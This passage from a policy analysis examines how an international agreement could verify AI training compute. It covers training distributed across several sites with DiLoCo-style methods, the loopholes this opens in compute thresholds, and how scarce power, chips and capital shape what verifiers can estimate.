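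The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and the talks on a complete ban failed. Later that year they signed a treaty that did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspections.

AI negotiators could make a similar compromise by choosing a cap high enough that a site near the detection floor would need years to exceed it. They would then have to accept every run below the cap, including some they considered dangerous. A lower cap would require them to allow more inspections or accept more doubt. Harack and colleagues treat how certain a verifier must be as one of the political choices in designing an agreement.

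More inspections would not necessarily make an agreement easier to reach. War on the Rocks warns that inspectors who check computing sites may also learn how fast a country could expand its AI work and which sites serve its military. Better analysis of the same data would help inspectors find violations but also reveal more of these secrets, so a government might reasonably offer less access as the other side's tools improved.

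The parties can at least decide in advance what to do with evidence that falls short of proof. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation. If doubts remained, the verifier could demand more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of particular clusters or partial penalties. If 500 buildings looked suspicious, the verifier would first request an explanation for each, and inspectors would need to visit only the ones whose owners had no good answer.

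## Training spread over several sites

A high cap on training compute protects against small hidden sites only if each trains alone. A site with 10,000 H100e, near the detection floor, would need more than four years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Ten such sites training one model together could reach it in under six months if splitting the work caused no loss of efficiency. The loss depends largely on how much data the sites have to exchange, and researchers have cut that amount greatly since 2023.

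### Why training needs fast links

A training run's power use swings because the chips pause after every step to pool their results. In the usual method, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes part of a large batch of text. The groups then average their gradients, which are lists of corrections to the weights.

A gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. At 32 bits per number, its gradient takes up 2.7 terabytes. Sending and receiving one gradient over a home connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second would take 8 days. Training needs about 235,000 updates, so the run would last 5,000 years.

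Links inside data centres are thousands of times faster. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives 400 gigabits per second as a standard speed. One such link would cut each exchange to under two minutes, but the 235,000 exchanges would still take about 290 days. Data centres therefore use many links at once, with 72 in a single rack of 72 B200 chips.

### Joining campuses with fibre

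Large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). If developers lay enough fibre between sites, the sites can keep exchanging gradients at every step. In November 2025 Microsoft said it had linked its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, to operate as one system, GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports. The fibre is reserved for this network, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, and a company manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job" in TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"*.

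That is how Microsoft describes the network's purpose, but other companies have already trained models this way. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several buildings, probably close together, and NVIDIA tested a similar method on a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

Microsoft also said it had added over 120,000 "fiber miles" in a year. Network companies often count each strand in a cable separately. If Microsoft did so, and used standard cables with 288 strands, the addition would amount to about 420 miles of cable. Observers looking for the construction work could therefore find far less than 120,000 miles of trenches.

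Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines whether a developer could train a far larger model by joining sites near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States. These are its main assumptions:

| Item | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Sites | 23, each with about 300 to 800 MW |
| Total power | 10 GW, enough for about 3.7 million B200 chips |
| Network | A 4,800 km ring that carries 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second |
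| Model | 72 trillion weights, of which it uses 4 trillion for each token |
| Training text | 2,000 trillion tokens, in batches of 1.1 billion |
| Run | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, at 30 per cent utilisation |

At this batch size, the model needs about 1.8 million updates, so each can take no more than 4.8 seconds. At 16 bits per number, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits, which takes 190 milliseconds to send at 6 petabits per second. The signal takes another 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. The exchange takes less than 5 per cent as long as the calculation and would add at most five days to the run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

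The result depends heavily on the batch size. Beyond a certain point, adding more text to a batch does little to improve the gradient, and Epoch had to extrapolate to estimate that point for such a large run. DeepSeek-V3's largest batch had only 63 million tokens. If the best batch size for the model were a tenth of what Epoch assumed, the sites would have to exchange gradients ten times as often. That could lengthen the run by nearly half, unless the sites did much of the calculation during the exchanges.

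Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses, because separate ones need more permits, have more points of failure and are harder to engineer. Companies would spread training across sites if they could not get enough power in one place. These sites would be hard to hide, since even the smallest in Epoch's plan draws about 30 times as much power as the smallest detectable site. But an analyst who assumed that each site trained alone would put the largest run at less than a tenth of its true size.

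### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Sites can manage with far slower links if they exchange less often. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for a set number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights.
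4. The sites average these differences, and a second optimiser (the rule that turns corrections into new weights) applies the average to the starting weights.
5. Every site receives the resulting model and begins again.

With *M* sites, the average correction is

Δ = (1/*M*) × sum over all sites of (starting weights − that site's new weights).

The second optimiser has momentum, meaning it carries over part of earlier corrections. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google paper, reports that this produces much better models than averaging the weights. According to Epoch AI, sites can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which reduces traffic by up to 500-fold.

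In the original version of DiLoCo, the sites send the whole model at once and wait for one another. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and sends them one at a time while training continues. If the sites send 4-bit numbers, the method needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, also removes the need to wait. Each site reports its progress to a central program, which collects a fragment from the sites that are ready. The program gives more weight to sites that have processed more text, then sends the updated fragment back. If a site fails, the others carry on and it catches up later. The sites can also use different generations of chips. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) treats the exchanges as events that an operator can schedule around customers' work on the same infrastructure. Training and inference could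 then share a building and its network, which would make their traffic harder to tell apart.

### What the tests have found

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google tested the method by training a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods over the same distances. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method cut the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

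The resulting models were about as good as conventionally trained ones. In one comparison, they averaged 64.1 per cent on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4 per cent for conventional training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* found similarly close results for models with up to 9 billion weights, using eight groups of chips. It also found a limit to how far simple rounding can reduce the traffic. Rounding to 4 bits per number raised the model's error by only 0.09 per cent, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32 per cent.

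Epoch AI gives a less favourable estimate, based on earlier experiments. Going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of about 6. The two results may be compatible, because benchmark averages are noisy and a 1.5-fold difference in compute might barely change them.

In Rahman's modelled runs, letting the copies drift apart between exchanges wasted 2 to 10 per cent of the computing. Averaging copies that had learned from different data usually wasted much more, between 10 and 85 per cent. The loss rises with the number of copies but falls as models get larger. Researchers are also trying to reduce the loss directly. For example, *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tests methods that developers normally use to combine finished models.

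The largest published runs are still small:

| Run | Weights | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Google's longest 5-billion-weight test | 5 billion | About 3 × 10²² FLOP |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Grok 4, for comparison | Not disclosed | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The figure for Google's test assumes the usual six operations per weight for each token of training text. Covenant-72B, trained over the internet, was the largest published run of the DiLoCo type as of May 2026, according to Rahman. Its chips spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing, and its developers compressed the data exchanged during training 146-fold with little loss of quality. The run used about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. Nobody has publicly shown that the method works as well at the scale of frontier models, although a large company could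 have run bigger tests without publishing them.

Epoch AI found that the compute used for training over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts this will happen this decade, because independent projects would struggle to gather enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that speed, a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 100 days. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth roughly $30 billion, which would buy enough AI chips for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A frontier run over the internet is therefore possible in principle, but the owners of the Bitcoin equipment bought it because it earned them money.

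### Ten sites and one threshold

A site with 10,000 H100e can complete about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation. Ten such sites could match Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time if splitting the run between them did not reduce efficiency. Epoch's trend implies that ten sites would need about 1.6 times as much computing as one large site to get the same result, extending the run from 90 days to roughly 140. If Google's results hold at this scale, the delay would be much shorter.

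Suppose an agreement bans runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and inspectors look only for sites that could exceed that limit alone within 90 days. All ten sites would pass, although together they could exceed the limit fivefold. Whether a rule catches them depends on what it counts:

| What the rule counts | How the ten sites appear | What a verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at one site | Ten sites of 10,000 H100e | Access to each site |
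| Chips on one network | 100,000 H100e, if the rule covers slow links | A record of the links between sites |
| Chips owned or rented by one party | 100,000 H100e, if one party controls them | Ownership and rental records |
| FLOP used for one model | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Job records from every site |

Several laws already use total training compute as their measure. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ FLOP. Both laws still apply if a developer divides a run among ten sites, though a violation is then harder for outsiders to notice.

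A network threshold needs a definition of "linked" that covers slow connections. Rahman describes US reporting rules, proposed under an executive order that ended in January 2025, for clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second (about 50,000 H100e) and were connected at over 300 gigabits per second. If fast fibre joined the ten sites, they would count as one cluster of 100,000 H100e and exceed the threshold. If they used Decoupled DiLoCo over links of 5 gigabits per second, they would count as ten clusters and none would have to be reported. The US rule of November 2026 adds together linked data centres that work as a unified whole, so it could avoid this gap if regulators count slow links too.

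Counting chips by owner avoids having to establish whether sites are linked, but it could miss a developer that rents from ten owners or uses shell companies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large cloud companies that train across their own clusters from communities that train over the internet. A threshold per owner would suit the companies but not the communities, whose participants might each own only a few chips. Regulators would need to count the chips a developer uses as well as those it owns, and to make whoever coordinates a shared run responsible for the total.

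The gap could extend beyond ten sites. Rahman concludes from a simulation that developers could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold by using sites that are each too small to report, though at a higher cost. The simulation relies on experiments with at most 16 copies of models that had no more than 16 billion weights. It extrapolates to as many as 250 times more copies, so its estimates for the largest runs are less reliable than its general conclusion.

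### What spreading does not hide

The ten sites would still need at least as many chips as one large site. Their 100,000 H100e are about 0.5 per cent of the roughly 20 million that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Verifiers would have to account for 99.5 per cent of the world's stock to rule out that many missing chips, compared with 99.95 per cent for a single site of 10,000. Public data are not accurate enough for either, but 99.5 per cent is much easier to reach.

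The total cost and power use would also remain large. With GB200 chips, the ten sites would need about 83 megawatts of IT power and cost a little over $3 billion at Epoch's standard rate of $38 billion per gigawatt. However, each utility would see only its own customer, and each bank might see only one payment, so someone would have to add up the figures. That requires common records of owners and tenants across all the places involved.

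More sites also give investigators more chances to find one. If they had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each site, they would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. That chance would be lower if the same careful people had hidden all of them. But one discovery could lead to the others through suppliers, staff or network records. Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time, since the newest methods let a run continue when one site drops out.

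Fibre is a useful clue only when sites exchange gradients at every step. A cable that carries petabits per second needs construction permits, contractors and special equipment at both ends. Google used a few gigabits per second, which Douillard says is relatively achievable with existing connections between data centres. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so an observer would have to recognise training traffic between the sites from its volume and timing, which an owner could disguise.

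Rahman therefore rates traffic monitoring as the weakest of six possible responses:

| Response | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Threshold for chip memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
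| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and nobody has tested the measures against a real hidden network. The high rating for a registry seems reasonable because spreading out a run wastes computing power and so requires more chips. But most existing chips cannot report their location, and an owner could combine unregistered older chips with newer ones. Whistleblower programmes benefit because installing and maintaining equipment in many places takes more staff.

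The memory threshold addresses a weakness in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which sets its monitoring limit at the computing power of 16 H100s and doesn't limit memory. Some chips have far more memory than others of similar speed, so a cluster below that limit can hold a larger model than its speed suggests. Rahman, who works at the same institute, would also require registration of clusters with more memory than 16 H100s. A violator would then have to train smaller models or divide each copy of a model among several sites. Rahman estimates that the rule would raise the cost of an illegal 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half, which would deter some developers but probably not a determined state.

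Limits on links are more promising inside declared data centres, where inspectors can check the cables. In the earlier example, a group of chips had a link of 1 megabyte per second, and one exchange for a model with a trillion weights took 23 days. At that rate, ordinary training with 100,000 exchanges would take over 6,000 years. If the groups exchanged data only every 500 steps and used 4-bit numbers, they would need 200 exchanges of about 6 days each, which would take a little over three years. Stronger compression would shorten that further, so inspectors could not rely on the original limit for long.

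### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining because much of the work consists of generating text. Sites can generate answers separately and send them to a central site, which scores them and updates the weights. A billion tokens at four bytes each take up 4 gigabytes, far less than the 2.7-terabyte gradient in the DeepSeek example. The generating sites need updated copies of the model, but they can use a version 2 to 5 updates old, so they do not have to stop and wait for the newest one. Epoch AI describes how more than 800 separate nodes generated answers to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. The generating network used four times as much computing as the machines that updated the model, so an inspector who counted only those machines would have missed four fifths of the total.

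Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that governments should still be able to track who is training frontier models, but that a shift to reinforcement learning could make this harder. Sites that generate answers for reinforcement learning would look from outside like data centres serving customers. One difference is that a chatbot can run on the same weights for weeks, while these sites need new weights every few updates. Inspectors who controlled a site's network links could notice the new weights arriving without reading any of the text.

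## How the scarcest input affects verification

Power, chips and money each put a ceiling on how much training a company or country can do, and the ceilings are rarely at the same height. Spare electricity is no use without chips, and a chip in a warehouse computes nothing. So

usable computing ≤ the smallest of (what the power supply can support, what the chips can do, what the money can pay for).

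The scarcest input is the one that allows the least computing, so an observer can measure it to estimate roughly how much computing is possible. Measuring a more abundant input also gives a valid upper limit, but that limit may be several times too high.

Money works differently from power and chips. A shortage of credit mainly limits what a company can add, because the company keeps the chips and buildings it has already paid for.

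### One country, two shortages

Suppose a country has power and data centre space for 500,000 B200 chips but owns only 200,000. In 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation, its chips could perform 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Someone who knew only the power supply, a little over 1 gigawatt, would estimate 6.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

If an agreement banned runs above 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a chip count would show that the country could not exceed the limit in 90 days. The power figure could not show this, even if it were measured more accurately. With an error of up to 1.4 times in either direction, typical of satellite estimates, the analyst would conclude that the country could power between 357,000 and 700,000 chips, and even the lower figure is far above the number it owns.

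In the opposite case, power is the scarce input. The country owns 500,000 chips but can power only 200,000, and the other 300,000 are in storage. Sales records now give the inflated figure of 6.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The satellite estimate, with the same error as before, ranges from 1.9 to 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, entirely below the limit.

Which input is scarce also determines which events an observer should watch for. In the first case, a delivery of 50,000 chips would raise capacity by a quarter, but a new substation would not raise it. In the second, one more building like those at Abilene would bring 50,000 stored chips into use without any new chip purchases.

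Stored chips are also easier to divert. If an owner moved 10,000 B200s from a working data centre to a secret one, the first site's power load would fall by about 21 megawatts. Taking the same chips from a warehouse would cause no such drop for monitors to detect.

### Where power and buildings are short

Parts of the United States resemble the second case. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) summarises internal Amazon emails seen by Business Insider. Amazon's cloud business expected to take about $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 racks in August 2026 and roughly $3 billion more every month. Some sites lacked the power to run them, so Amazon stored racks in warehouses, and one team complained that it had no clear forecast for installing them. At Epoch's standard cost of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, the August racks would need about 190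 megawatts, nearly as much as two buildings at Abilene.

It is unclear how many of these racks are idle. Amazon called storing finished racks "best business practice", and IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* points out that the emails do not show that all the racks are unused. Chips may also sit unused because of unfinished buildings or poor system design (Singh 2026, *Explained*). A verifier would need Amazon's own inventory to correct a chip count for racks in storage.

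A Bloomberg column summarised by Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, gives evidence of a wider shortage. Morgan Stanley expects that by 2028 American developers will lack about a third of the power needed for the chips it predicts companies will buy. Construction has not started on half of the large data centre projects announced this year. AI companies hold almost $350 billion of assets that are not yet in use, though this total may include half-built data centres as well as chips. The column also says that the largest cloud companies usually buy servers only months before a site opens, because stored chips go out of date. If so, Amazon's early purchases may be unusual, and chip counts would overstate some companies' working capacity much more than others'.

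Sources disagree about whether power is the main constraint. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, an online summary of his views, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel believes the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year and expects memory and logic chips to run short instead. A Stanford course website describes energy as the bottleneck, with energy capacity growing by 15 per cent a year and chip production by 45 per cent. But growth rates alone don't show which input is scarcest today. If the first country's power and chips grew at those rates, chips would remain the limiting input for almost four years. Patel and Morgan Stanley could also both be right, since he is looking ahead to 2030 and the bank is considering where American developers can install chips before then.

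Even where power is the scarcest input, the maximum amount of computing rises as chips improve. BloombergNEF, a research firm cited in the same column, suggests that companies could replace old chips in existing data centres with newer ones. According to Epoch AI, the record for power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven.

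### Where chips are short

China is closer to the first case. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that China generates at least as much electricity as the United States but is far behind in AI hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* relays a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that the developer Z.ai has finished a gigawatt data centre for Chinese chips and switched on part of it. At the ratio of computing to power that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger site, a full gigawatt of IT power would require about 480,000 H100e, more than half of the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce for all its customers in 2026. If the gigawatt includes cooling, the share is still about two fifths. An observer could see the building and its substation and still know very little about how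 many chips were inside.

DeepSeek's plans show a similar gap. TechNode (2026) reports that the company intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, on a schedule that depends on Huawei's production. They would need 220 to 280 megawatts, judging by a building planned for the same chips at Horinger. The whole project is planned for about a gigawatt, so an analyst who assumed the finished site was full would overestimate the number of chips about fourfold. DeepSeek also plans to use these chips only for inference, so even an exact count would overstate its training capacity.

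Total chip counts can mislead about training in other ways. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, July 2025) described China's chip supply as divided among dozens of developers. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. But owners can change such plans, and Z.ai has since reportedly trained its GLM-5.2 model entirely on Huawei chips.

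The scarcest input also limits chip production, because a chip needs both logic dies and memory. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Counting only the dies would have given an estimate of up to 750,000 chips, even allowing for two dies per chip.

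Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how Huawei has worked around the shortage:

| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Estimated production in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

An inspector who tracked only Chinese HBM would account for 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. Even a perfect record of all HBM would miss half the chips, because Huawei appears to have designed the 950PR to work without HBM. The 950PR is meant for the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's text, and it moves data more slowly, so the HBM record would still cover the chips with the fastest memory.

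Memory will also become a less reliable guide to computing capacity as it becomes less scarce. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from almost threefold to ninefold. By then, verifiers will need to know how fast each company's chips are as well as how much memory they contain.

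### Where credit is short

Observers disagree most about whether money is scarce. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors still committed nearly $50 billion of debt to it, $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres. The interest rates they accepted give some idea of how worried they were: 5.75 per cent on the largest part of the chip debt, which Broadcom partly guarantees, and 8.5 per cent on $4.5 billion that has no guarantee and ranks behind the rest for repayment. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and describes sites with a power connection as scarce. However, Anthropic was growing exceptionally fast and had rich suppliers willing to back its debts.

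An article in The Information calls capital the main bottleneck and introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These firms need large sums to buy the AI chips they rent out, so their executives know the lending market well but also have an interest in attracting lenders. Wallstreetcn reports that lenders have become more cautious and that CoreWeave's data centre bonds pay 9.25 per cent, 2.7 percentage points more than comparable bonds. One developer can therefore borrow easily in the same month that another faces high rates.

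Announced projects are a poor guide to capacity, whatever delays them. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, disclosed contracts for 8.8 gigawatts of data centres, most of them for OpenAI. Only a very small part is under construction and none is operating, according to Wallstreetcn, even though Nvidia has offered to guarantee $105 billion of OpenAI's rent. The Week's *Data centers* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may be built in the near term.

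Credit is only part of the reason for the shortfall. The Week also lists shortages of workers and gas turbines, slow permits and local opposition. For example, after regulators blocked a gas pipeline, Oracle gave formal notice that its Project Jupiter data centre in New Mexico might be delayed or cancelled. An analyst who knew everything about that project's finances could still have got its opening date wrong.

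The amount lenders have paid out is better evidence of chip deliveries than the loan total, which shows only what the parties intend. Anthropic's chip lenders pay out their $34.5 billion loan in about 16 instalments as the racks arrive, and expect to have paid about $24 billion by summer 2027.

### What a pause changes

A pause in training would free chips for inference, which is in high demand. In April 2026 Anthropic did not have enough capacity for its paying customers, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). After launching its Kimi K3 model, the Chinese developer Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers so that it could serve existing ones, Tom's Hardware reports.

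Other uses might quickly absorb the computing capacity freed by a pause. Epoch AI's estimates imply that five frontier developers used about 31 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If half of that went to research and training, as at OpenAI, pausing this work at all five would free about 15 per cent of the world total. That total grew 2.6-fold in a year. If demand for other uses grew as fast, it would absorb the freed capacity in about two months, so any dip in electricity use would be brief.

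A pause could also end the power shortage that made verification easier. Suppose the second country stops buying chips when a pause begins, but builders finish the data centres already under contract. Six buildings like those at Abilene would be enough to run all 300,000 stored chips. The largest possible 90-day training run would rise from 2.7 × 10²⁷ to 6.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP without any new purchases, and inspectors could no longer rely on the power supply to keep the country below the limit. A freeze on chip purchases would therefore have to begin with a count of the chips already in storage.

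A trade deal could have a similar effect in China. McGuire calculates that exports of three million Nvidia H200s would give the country more computing power than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips would more than double China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. They would need over 4 gigawatts of IT power, about 26 times as much as Horinger has now. If the buildings were not ready, finished data centres could become the scarcest input, as in parts of the United States. The "hardwired pause" would instead deliberately keep training-capable chips scarce.

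If verifiers missed a country doubling its training compute, that country might gain about three months, by a rough calculation. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing as Chinese ones, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each is worth about three months. ChinaTalk uses similar reasoning to argue that American companies could give up much of their computing and keep their lead, especially while China is short of chips. Large legal chip imports by China would weaken that argument.

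### Where the argument can go wrong

National totals can hide local shortages. Suppose the first country's north has power for 400,000 chips but only 50,000 chips, while its south has power for 100,000 and owns 150,000. The country still has power for 500,000 chips and owns 200,000, but only 150,000 can run until someone moves the other 50,000 north. The total number of chips is still a valid ceiling, but it is a third too high. Verifiers can get a more accurate ceiling by calculating one for each site and adding up the results. They should also look beyond each company's own sites, because a company short of power can rent computing from another, and SpaceX already charges high prices for it.

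What is scarce can also change quickly, and it may be customers rather than power, chips or money. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) described a glut of Chinese AI data centres with poorly matched chips and weak demand. It cited a report that privately held servers used less than 5 per cent of their processor capacity. That figure was for ordinary processors, so it does not measure idle AI chips, but it does illustrate how demand can fall short of capacity.

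The input that is easiest to observe may be hard to control. Outsiders can measure a large Chinese power supply, but the United States cannot switch it off. American export controls restrict chips, but chips are much harder to track after a sale. A shortage also gives owners a reason to find substitutes or break the rules. Huawei designed a chip that uses slower memory, American developers generate power from gas on site when the grid cannot supply them, and smugglers have taken hundreds of thousands of chips to China.

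Experts can misjudge what is scarce, too. SemiAnalysis's forecast of Huawei's 2025 production now looks far too low, since Epoch estimates the company made about 800,000 chips. Stockpiled and smuggled memory probably explains much of the difference. The Week quotes a Wall Street Journal columnist who suggests that even chipmakers may not know how many data centres developers are building or how many are idle.

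A verifier can use the lowest ceiling as the limit without knowing which input actually constrains training, because each ceiling is valid on its own. But this works only if the counts are complete. If the first country had 100,000 smuggled chips that nobody had counted, its true capacity would be 300,000 chips, 50% more than the apparent ceiling of 200,000. The lowest figure may therefore be the one with the most missing. If a country has spare power and a low chip count, the verifier should check that count carefully, since any hidden chips could be used immediately.

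The table compares the three inputs on the five questions from the first section. In any given place, the column for the scarcest input deserves the most weight.

| Question | Power and buildings | Chips | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| How small a facility does it show? | About 10 MW at best from images, more often 50–100 MW; a meter on site can show far less | One chip if inspectors have serial numbers; public totals can be wrong by a million H100e | A $500 million purchase can vanish in a large company's accounts but stand out at a small company's bank |
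| How early does it appear? | Construction often shows a year or more ahead; the electrical load appears only when chips start running | Weeks or months before use for legal sales; smuggling may surface years later | Often 12–18 months before use, but publication can take months |
| Does it identify the owner? | Often, through permits; the tenant may stay secret | Usually the first buyer; less reliably after a resale | Usually the borrower or tenant; shell companies can hide the real owner |
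| Does it separate training from other work? | Only with very fast readings, and smoothing can hide the pattern | No, unless the chip can do only one kind of work or reports its use | Barely; some accounts separate research from serving customers |
| How easily can the owner falsify it? | Hard at a large site; easier with small sites or power made on site | Fairly easily, with false labels, dummy servers or resales | Risky for a listed company; much easier for a state or a private buyer |
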